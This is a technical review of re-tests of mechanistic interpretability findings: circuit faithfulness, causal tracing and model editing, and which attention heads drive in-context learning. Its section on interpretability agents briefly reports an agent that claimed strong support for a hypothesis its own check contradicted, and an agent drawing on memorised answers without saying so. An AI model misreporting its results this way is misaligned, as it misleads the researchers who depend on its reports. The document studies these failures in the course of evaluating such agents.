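Much of the divergence in the first two columns comes from mixing unrelated sentences, but the IOI and docstring circuits still fail when the sentences are matched. In one matched pair, Brandon and Rachel are at a garden and Rachel gives a kiss. The full model correctly continues with "Brandon", while the circuit gives "Rachel" a much higher probability.

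Kisses and necklaces are common among the worst IOI cases, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate components outside the circuit. They did not look for those components, and their prompts used only eight objects, so this is still a guess. In four of the ten worst matched pairs, the corrupted sentence happened to contain one of the names from the clean sentence, which could have contributed to the circuit's poor performance.

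The greater-than circuit that Hanna and colleagues published in 2023 did well when re-tested. Even in the ten worst cases with unmatched prompts, its top answer matched the full model's. Those cases were the worst because the two prompts allow very different numbers of answers. For example, if a war began in 1694, only five two-digit endings are possible, whereas the corrupted prompt, with a year ending in 01, allows almost all of them.

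The IOI circuit also fails to reproduce most of the full model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared the 26-head circuit with GPT-2 small, counting only the two names as possible answers. Under mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong, and gave the right name on the rest. The circuit was still wrong far more often on the second group than on the first (15.2% against 0.5%), so it captures something about what makes those prompts hard.

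The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers on which the model was equally undecided. It therefore can't be due only to most mistakes being close calls, which any small change could reverse. Larger circuits from automated searches had the same weakness. The best of them, with 6,498 connections, reproduced 41.7% of the mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for missing components among 3,574 combinations of a head and a token position outside the circuit, and added 63 of them. They tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts. The model got 225 of these wrong, and the share of those mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Adding matched random combinations instead helped less. With the 63 additions, the circuit's agreement with the model on the other prompts fell by 0.41 percentage points.

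With the additions, the circuit matched the model on about 137 more mistakes but lost about 106 correct answers. Overall agreement therefore hardly changed, and an average over all prompts would not have shown that anything was missing. The published heads still matter, but they do not fully explain the model's choices.

The published circuit for the docstring task also reproduced the model's errors less often than its correct answers. Under mean ablation, it matched 77.1% of the correct answers and 35.8% of the errors. A circuit of 500 connections found by an automated method matched both about equally often, at 65.6% and 69.4%.

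### Prompts on which the stated algorithm should fail

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as an algorithm that finds the names, discards any that is repeated, and outputs the remaining one. This cannot work if both names are repeated. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on two kinds of prompt that repeat both names. DoubleIO adds a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. TripleIO adds another sentence about Mary, so her name appears three times and John's twice.

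The table shows the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. The last column is for circuits to which Nainani and colleagues added connections for the new prompts.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | Not needed |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model performs worse on the new prompts, but the original circuit performs almost as well as before. On TripleIO, the circuit's logit difference is 2.6 times the model's. These results are not reliable evidence that the circuit works more widely than its discoverers thought.

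The success is a side effect of the ablation. The circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from the second "Mary", because the original prompts had no second "Mary". The test replaces everything outside the circuit with mean activations, so these heads can detect only the repetition of "John", and the later heads steer the output away from that name. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after the second mention of the subject.

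Head 8.6 divides its attention roughly equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but attends mostly to "John" in the isolated circuit. Most of the circuit's other heads attend to much the same tokens as on the original prompts.

Nainani and colleagues then repeated the original search on the new prompts. The same heads had the largest effects, and no new name mover appeared. The extended circuits keep all 26 heads and all 110 connections, and add 10 connections for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. They reach a little under 80% of the full model's logit difference. The overlap in connections, 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO, is weaker evidence than the result for the heads, because Nainani and colleagues built the new circuits by adding to the old one, while their search for heads covered all 144.

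The circuit therefore contained the same heads on the changed prompts, with mostly the same roles. However, the stated algorithm is not a full account of the model's behaviour, because it cannot explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. That choice seems to depend partly on the order of the names. On DoubleIO prompts, the model's logit difference was 2.83 when Mary came first and 1.20 when John did. Head 2.2, a previous token head, attended about twice as strongly to whichever name came first.

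### Hypothesis tests of six circuits

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without a standard of comparison. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* sets three strict standards:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts, within ten percentage points.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the score of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's score.
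- Minimality: removing any connection should change the circuit's score more than removing at least 90% of randomly added connections does.

The researchers applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and four circuits found in trained models. The induction circuit comes from a two-layer model that Conmy and colleagues studied.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
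| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring result is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The main results list this circuit as minimal, but the appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as passing. The appendix also reports that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's connections stand out from random ones.

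The circuits that failed the equivalence test failed by a wide margin. The IOI circuit outperformed the full model on 24% of prompts, and the other three outperformed it on 3% to 10%. The independence test is harder to interpret, because a circuit passes if the test finds no dependence, and a small sample makes dependence harder to find. The induction data had only 40 passages, and the researchers did not measure how often the test misses a real dependence.

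Two milder tests compared the circuits with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing an equally large random set of connections from the rest of the model. This still held for every circuit except the docstring one when the random sets could come from anywhere in the model.

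The published circuits are therefore far better than chance, but they contain unnecessary parts. The researchers could delete about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about 50% of the greater-than circuit's with little loss of faithfulness. The greater-than circuit did poorly on minimality but well in the search for bad prompts, which is possible because unnecessary connections do not make a circuit's answers wrong.

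### Components shared between tasks

A circuit can pass tests of faithfulness and necessity and still reveal little about its task if the model depends on the same components for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested for this on six tasks, including IOI, addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers selected the 10% of heads and MLP blocks with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its prompts. They zero-ablated each task's circuit and measured the accuracy lost on every task. The "specificity gap" is a task's loss from ablating its own circuit minus its average loss from ablating the other five. They did the same for individual neurons, and used both EAP-IG and RelP, another method that estimates effects without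 patching each component.

| Parts | Method | Share of each prompt's parts in the task circuit (median) | Specificity gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were stable across prompts, and on most tasks ablating them did more damage than ablating matched random components. But with EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit was almost as harmful as ablating the task's own. The circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of the same task, so the choice of method affected which components were selected more than the choice of task did.

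This contradicts any claim that such a circuit is specific to one task. Comparing the circuit with random components would not have revealed the problem, because the shared components matter more than random ones for every task. Ablating the circuits of unrelated tasks as well would reveal it.

Even the components found for only one task in a pair were rarely specific to that task. The exception was addition, where ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

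The result is weaker evidence about the 26 heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, because MLP blocks make up much of the shared part. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads attended mainly to the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits. Ablating so many whole blocks may also damage a model so badly that any difference between tasks disappears. However, mean ablation, which is usually gentler, gave the same overall result.

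Because addition and science questions also share most of their components, overlap alone cannot establish that two tasks use the same algorithm. Merullo and colleagues took overlap as a sign of a shared algorithm when they found that IOI shares most of its important heads with the task of naming an object's colour. Their case also rests on what the heads do in each task, which the new results do not contradict.

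Neurons were much more specific, but few recurred across prompts, so a list of neurons did not describe a task as a whole. For IOI, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, so the circuit was not necessary.

### AI agents that repeat circuit analyses

Re-testing a circuit by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to give the work to AI agents. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, gave it the components from six published analyses and asked it to work out what each one does. The agent could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and write new prompts, and it ran about 14 experiments per component. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones.

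The agent often agreed with the human researchers, and some of its disagreements exposed problems in their accounts. Tigges and colleagues had called head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous token head in their analysis of IOI. The agent did not consistently find that pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. This weakens the label but doesn't refute it, because few heads would reach 42% and the original label concerned IOI sentences.

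The agent also questioned Prakash and colleagues' description of a group of heads in LLaMA-7B. They had described the heads as fetching the contents of a box in prompts such as "the apple is in box C", but several of the heads did not do this consistently. Prakash also co-wrote the new study.

Agreement between the agent and the published work is weaker evidence than these disagreements, because the agent could have reached the published answer without analysing the model:

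- Memory: asked about the IOI circuit without running any experiments, Claude listed its classes of heads and most of their members. It also put heads 1.4 and 2.2 among the duplicate token heads, where Wang and colleagues did not have them. GPT-5, the judge, remembered the circuit too.
- Guesswork: for the box task, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one. Only a few kinds of explanation are common in this field, which makes a plausible guess easy.

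Memorisation was hard to notice because Claude did not mention recognising the task during its analysis and usually avoided the original paper's terms. A simpler system that wrote its answer in a single pass from a fixed set of results agreed with the published accounts about as often as the agent did, so the agent's ability to design its own experiments made little difference to its score.

Haklay and colleagues mixed the IOI results with shuffled data to test whether Claude was analysing the results or relying on memory. If it relied only on memory, the noise would not affect its score. The score fell sharply once more than 70% of the data was noise, so Claude was using the experiments to some extent. Below that level the score hardly changed, which is consistent with either memory or an ability to analyse the data despite the noise.

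They also tested the published classes of heads without using any descriptions of the heads. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They used the size of the change as a distance between heads and scored existing groupings, including the published classes, from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are closer to their own group than to others. The published classes scored 0.21 for IOI but only 0.02 for the colour task, while random groups scored −0.28 on both. This is independent support for the IOI classes, and a language model's memory cannot have influenced it.

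Another way to avoid memorised answers is to use circuits that nobody has published an analysis of. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, and left out IOI. The best agent chose the correct role from five general options for 79% of components, while always choosing the most common role would have been correct for 44%. The agents' written descriptions were less reliable, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The agents usually formed sensible hypotheses but often failed to test them properly.

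An agent's conclusion can also conflict with its own results. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated replication of the IOI circuit in which the agent claimed strong support for the hypothesis, although its check of the circuit had given a performance of −4.2%.

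## Re-tests of where factual knowledge is located

When GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", it has to get the answer from its weights, because the prompt does not contain it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) concluded that the model does this in the MLP blocks of its middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Later researchers have re-tested this claim with other corruptions, metrics and models, and parts of it have not held up.

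### Causal tracing

The 2022 method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that restores clean activations in a corrupted run, with random noise in place of a second prompt. For each of 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly, Meng and colleagues added noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the input vectors. They then restored the clean activation at one token and layer at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

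The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 raised it by 8.7 percentage points. Late layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, which is expected because the model makes its prediction there.

The researchers then restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs. Restoring a single block of either kind had a negligible effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points for the window centred on layer 17, while the attention effect reached only 1.6 points.

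Another test restored the residual stream but held the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring a low layer then hardly helped, whereas restoring a higher layer helped almost as much as before. The MLP blocks in between must therefore contribute something necessary for the answer. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values did not have a similar effect.

Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP blocks together accumulate information about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of these blocks could store any fact, so their claim was about a band of layers rather than a single layer. They found similar patterns in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although attention in the first layers was more prominent there. Some facts were exceptions. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi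 Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

### Noise or a different subject

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the MLP experiment on 145 pairs of prompts. Instead of adding noise, they replaced the subject with another that had the same number of tokens, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. With a window of five layers, GPT-2 XL had a clear peak around layer 16 when noise was used, but that peak no longer stood out when the subject was replaced. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject. This weakens the evidence for a mid-layer site but does not point to another one.

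They suspect, based on evidence from the IOI task, that noise pushes the model into states that never occurred in training. On ordinary sentences, the name mover heads gave 58% of their attention to the right name. When they added noise to the second mention of the subject, the heads gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the wrong one. When they instead changed that mention to the other name, the heads kept their normal pattern, with the two names' roles swapped. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after the name change, but only about half of it after noise.

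On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as adding noise did. Because noise can make peaks either sharper or flatter than replacement does, researchers can't correct noise-based results by a fixed factor.

The metric affected which token seemed to matter. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers and divided the total for the subject's last token by the total for its middle tokens:

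| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Different subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens had the larger total, which reverses the original ranking. But because these totals include the first layers, where GPT-2's MLP blocks have large effects on any task, they are a poor guide to the middle layers.

### How a window can create a peak

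Zhang and Nanda found only a weak peak in the middle layers when they restored MLP blocks one at a time. They then compared the effect of restoring several blocks together with the sum of the blocks' separate effects. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect by probability, as in the original experiment, the joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

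An invented example shows how a window can make a broad effect look concentrated. Suppose the right answer has only one competitor, and noise leaves the right answer 4 logits behind. Each MLP block restored in layers 5 to 9 gains the right answer 1 logit, and restoring any other block has no effect. The table shows how many percentage points the right answer's probability rises, with each window listed under its central layer.

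| Layer | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block restored | 0 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate effects of five blocks, added up | 2.9 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 14.7 | 11.8 | 8.8 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Five blocks restored together | 2.9 | 10.1 | 25.1 | 48.2 | 71.3 | 48.2 | 25.1 | 10.1 | 2.9 |

The five blocks matter equally, but both window rows peak at layer 7 because only the window centred there covers all five. Restoring the blocks together makes the peak almost five times as high as the sum of their separate effects. Probability rises slowly at first and then faster as the logit increases, so the first added logit raises it by 2.9 percentage points and the fifth by 23.1. On the logit scale, the joint effect would equal the sum of the separate effects.

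In GPT-2 XL, restoring a window of layers typically produced a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects. This held under both metrics, so the shape of the probability scale cannot be the only cause. Zhang and Nanda suggest that a window also keeps corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, and that several layers may together do something that none can do alone. In the second case, the joint effect is real but belongs to the whole window rather than to its central layer.

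### Whether tracing predicts where to edit

To support their claim that mid-layer MLP blocks store facts, Meng and colleagues edited facts in a model. An MLP block's second weight matrix, W, converts the activations of its neurons into the block's output. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), makes a small change to W in one layer so that the subject's activations lead to a new answer, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle. The edits worked well, which they took as confirmation of their claim.

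Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this inference one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each fact separately at nine of the 28 layers. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the usual targets for editing. If p is the probability of the new, false answer, their measure of success was

rewrite score = (p after the edit − p before) / (1 − p before).

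An edit that raises p from 0.10 to 0.91 scores 0.9. If a fact is easiest to edit where the model stores it, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should have high scores there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

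ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variance to explain. But the result also held where success was less uniform. Across four editing methods and five editing problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to produce the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is the problem most like causal tracing.

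Edits also worked at layers 1 and 25, so successful edits no longer support the mid-layer claim. These results do not show that tracing misidentifies where the information is during a normal run. Hase and colleagues believe that tracing does reveal this, and point out that ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens, as expected from the tracing results. They propose that many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. This extends the original conjecture about middle layers to most of the model.

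### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explained how an edit can succeed in a layer that does not store the fact. Their explanation starts from subspace patching, which copies only part of an activation from one prompt to another. If v is a direction of length 1, and h(A) and h(B) are a component's activations on prompts A and B, patching from A into B gives

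h(B) + [v · h(A) − v · h(B)] v.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but later layers ignore it. The second can affect the output but is 0 on both prompts. Copying the whole activation from A into the run on B replaces (−1, 0) with (1, 0), which does not change the output. But copying only the component along the diagonal direction, v = (1, 1)/√2, gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the patch changes the output through a dormant pathway, even though neither number carries information from the prompt to the output in normal runs.

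MLP blocks provide many opportunities for this. In GPT-2 small, the block's output matrix W converts 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the block's output. On IOI, the researchers trained a direction in the MLP block of layer 8 to carry the order of the two names. Patching along it lowered the logit difference by 46.7%. Removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the output shrank this reduction to 13.5%, and patching the block's whole activation raised the logit difference by 8%. The researchers also found an effective direction in an MLP block with random weights.

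A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. The reductions were 140.7% for the full direction, 127.5% without the part that the name mover heads ignore, and 123.6% for the whole activation. A reduction above 100% means the model now prefers the other name.

Makelov and colleagues trained directions in GPT-2 XL that replaced one fact's answer with another's, such as changing "Paris" to "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". The replacement again failed without the part of the direction that W maps to zero, and patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

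The link to ROME comes from comparing what each intervention adds to the block's output. ROME changes W to W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors, so for a neuron activation x it adds (b · x)a. Removing the part of x along a direction v, whose length need not be 1 here, adds −(v · x)Wv. The two match if Wv points along a and v · x tracks b · x with the opposite sign. Adding a vector that W maps to zero to v leaves Wv unchanged, so a suitable choice can improve the second match without affecting the first.

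In layers 20 to 35, the two interventions were very similar. Without the part that W ignores, the substitute for ROME had rewrite scores below 0.001. An edit can therefore work through a dormant pathway in a layer that normally contributes nothing to the fact. Makelov and colleagues do not call such an edit spurious, since editing is supposed to change the model, but it would be a mistake to infer that the layer stored the fact.

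### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the method for training directions. They argue that information often lies partly along directions that later weights ignore, and they regard this as a fact about the geometry of a network's activations.

They also argue that the check rejects genuine directions. Their example is a toy network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries the signal to the output, so its direction is genuine. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. If the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output is removed first, patching changes the output to 1.8 instead.

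This result depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as in the original check, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this example it eliminates the loss. The example also doesn't show that the check works, because the output is a single number. Every direction that affects it leaves the same remaining direction after rescaling, so the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory would pass too.

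Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. On IOI, patching along the MLP direction produced the expected change of answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the logit difference fell by 46.7%. They read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Patching along a direction in the residual stream produced the expected change in 70% of cases. In the factual experiment, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may have learned only to produce one answer.

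The second objection matters less for the link to editing, because ROME also fits each edit to a single fact, and explaining why edits work in so many layers requires only one suitable direction per fact. But a direction that works on a single pair is poor evidence for claims about how a model represents facts in general, and the two groups agree that end-to-end success alone is not enough to interpret such a direction.

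### The claim in newer models

The original claim specified a token, a kind of component and a range of layers. Re-tests have best supported the choice of token. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models and found an early site at the subject's last token in all of them. Two of the four, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching and found an early site across the tokens of the entity's name in every language model tested. This second result supports the importance of the subject but not specifically of its last token.

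The claim applies only to facts the model recalls from its weights. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tested two Qwen models on facts stated in the prompt. Patching the subject in the question recovered none of the effect at any layer, while patching the stated answer recovered all of it up to the late layers.

The evidence on MLP blocks is more mixed. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing over all layers of 17 models, with 100 facts per model. Early MLP blocks had the largest effects in most GPT and Llama models. Of the four models in the main results, the two based on Qwen had their largest effects in early attention layers instead.

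A second test gave a different result for Qwen. Choe and colleagues restored the residual stream but held selected attention or MLP outputs at their noisy values. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, holding the attention outputs removed 8% of the effect, and holding the MLP outputs removed 84%. They then set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token and counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions were related to the subject. Zeroing early attention substantially lowered this count in most Qwen models, so they concluded that these models store many facts in early attention.

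The experiments show that Qwen depends on early attention, but not that it stores facts there. Early attention also gathers the parts of a multi-token name at its last token, and later MLP blocks could not identify the subject without this step. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also found an early contribution from attention in Qwen and in Dream, a model built from Qwen, but the main early site in both was still in the MLP blocks.

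Claims about exact layers have held up worst in re-tests. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) selected layer 19 of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, using one set of facts. On new facts, layer 21 had a slightly larger effect (0.496, against 0.457 for layer 19), so the paper treats layer 19 as part of a broader band of layers. The paper also tested individual experts, the MLP blocks in each layer, of which only some are used for a given token. The selected expert in a Qwen3 model had a larger effect than a matched control, but the one in Mixtral did not. In Mixtral, only the full set of experts used for a token reproduced the layer's effect.

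In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used 2,000 prompts per model to search for the layers needed to retrieve each fact. They first copied the subject's state after one layer into all later layers, so that the model could not process the subject further. The earliest layer at which the answer stayed correct was 4.6 on average in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, which has 36. Relative to model depth, both are earlier than the peak in GPT-2 XL.

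They then passed the subject's state through as few layers as possible and gave the skipped layers the state of a different subject. Most facts needed several layers, which contradicts any claim that one layer retrieves a fact. The paths skipped at least one layer for 78.6% of facts in Qwen but only 33.1% in Llama, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than Llama. The search treated each layer as a unit, so it did not separate attention from MLP blocks.

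When Hochman and colleagues continued the search into deeper layers, they found a different sufficient path for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths ended on average at layer 13.9 in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen, and deeper when the skipped layers no longer received another subject's state. The search was greedy, so it probably missed further paths. Nobody knows whether the models use the deeper paths in normal runs, but their existence is another reason why edits can succeed far from the traced layer. The mid-layer claim therefore still holds for a broad early-to-middle region at the subject, where MLP blocks usually matter most, but it does not give the location of individual facts.

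## Re-tests of which heads drive in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model may continue with "slow" without being told to name opposites. Researchers first attributed this ability to induction heads and later to another kind of head. Which kind they credited depended on how they measured in-context learning.

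### The induction-head account of 2022

Olsson and colleagues gave the first detailed account, which is now mainly of historical interest. They proposed that induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying, might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, rather than by performance on tasks, because a model that uses its context should predict later tokens better. The difference settled at about 0.4 early in training, so the 500th token typically gets about 1.5 times the probability of the 50th.

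Copying helps on this measure. Once a novel has mentioned the Dursleys, an induction head can complete the name whenever its first syllable appears again.

Their analysis covered 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They graded the evidence themselves:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLP blocks | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
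| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" came mainly from ablations. In small models without MLP blocks, removing induction heads eliminated almost all the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens. The paper has no ablations of its full-scale models.

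Induction heads normally rely on a previous token head in an earlier layer, so one-layer models cannot form them. In a second experiment, Olsson and colleagues removed the need for the earlier layer by changing the network so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than usual. This supports a causal role for induction heads, but Olsson and colleagues considered it weak evidence about large models, where the change made less difference.

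For large models, the main evidence was that induction heads formed during the same short period of training in which the models acquired more than 75% of their final in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that another development, such as learning to combine layers, could have caused both. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they also found induction heads that did more than literal copying. One matched words across translations, and another directed about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the right category.

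### Function-vector heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry information about the task itself. Their search covered every attention head in GPT-J, which has 448, and had four steps:

1. Run the model on prompts with ten correct examples of a task and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show what the task is.
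3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Average this rise over many tasks and prompts, and rank the heads by it.

The function vector for each task was the sum of the average outputs of its top ten heads. This vector was added to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. The table shows accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capitals and translation into French.

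| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only the questions that a model answers correctly when given ten genuine examples. In GPT-J, the vector therefore successfully replaced the examples in 57.5% of the cases where the examples worked.

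The ten heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would, but not all of them behave like induction heads on other repeated text. The search restored heads in corrupted runs, so it shows which heads can supply information about the task, but not whether the model needs them when the examples are intact.

### Separating the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested which heads drive in-context learning by ablating heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They gave every head two scores. The induction score is the head's average attention to the token an induction head should copy, measured over 1,000 random sequences that each appear twice. The function-vector score is how much the probability of the right answer rises under the procedure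 that Todd and colleagues used.

In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were related, since in most models the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

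This relationship makes a simple ablation hard to interpret. Ablating the top 10% of heads by induction score, for example, also removes a function-vector head at the 92nd percentile for induction. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the 1% to 20% of heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy (accuracy after ten examples) fell more than when they ablated random heads, as earlier studies had found. It fell even more when they ablated the heads with the highest function-vector scores.

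They then repeated the test, but left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place when ablating induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads in place when ablating function-vector heads. They used mean ablation, averaging over the task prompts, and evaluated the model on 19 tasks that they had not used to select the heads. They also measured the 2022 quantity, which they call the token-loss difference, on 10,000 ordinary texts.

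| Heads ablated | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing the top function-vector heads | About the same as random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger than for function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads, sparing the top induction heads | A large drop, with a wider gap in larger models | Smaller than for induction heads, with a narrower gap in larger models |

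The accuracy results were similar with zero ablation and with the output of another random head as the baseline. The two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy in the smallest model, Pythia-70M. In the smallest models, neither kind affected the token-loss difference more than random heads did.

The two measures probably disagree because they depend on different abilities. Ordinary text repeats names and phrases, which a head can copy. In a task such as naming opposites, the right answer usually isn't in the prompt, so literal copying can't produce it. Olsson and colleagues had distinguished the two meanings of in-context learning but expected few-shot performance to correlate with loss on average.

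Yin and Steinhardt's comparison also somewhat favours function-vector heads. The function-vector score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures only where a head attends. Shortlists based on attention often miss influential heads, so a list of induction heads is at a disadvantage. Evaluating on new tasks prevents selection from inflating the results for particular tasks, but it does not remove this difference between the scores.

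### Which claims reversed

Re-tests overturned the claim that induction heads are the main cause of few-shot learning in models above about a billion parameters. Other heads matter more, and induction heads with low function-vector scores contribute no more than random heads. The earlier ablation results held up. Removing induction heads does lower few-shot accuracy, but mainly because some of the removed heads are also function-vector heads.

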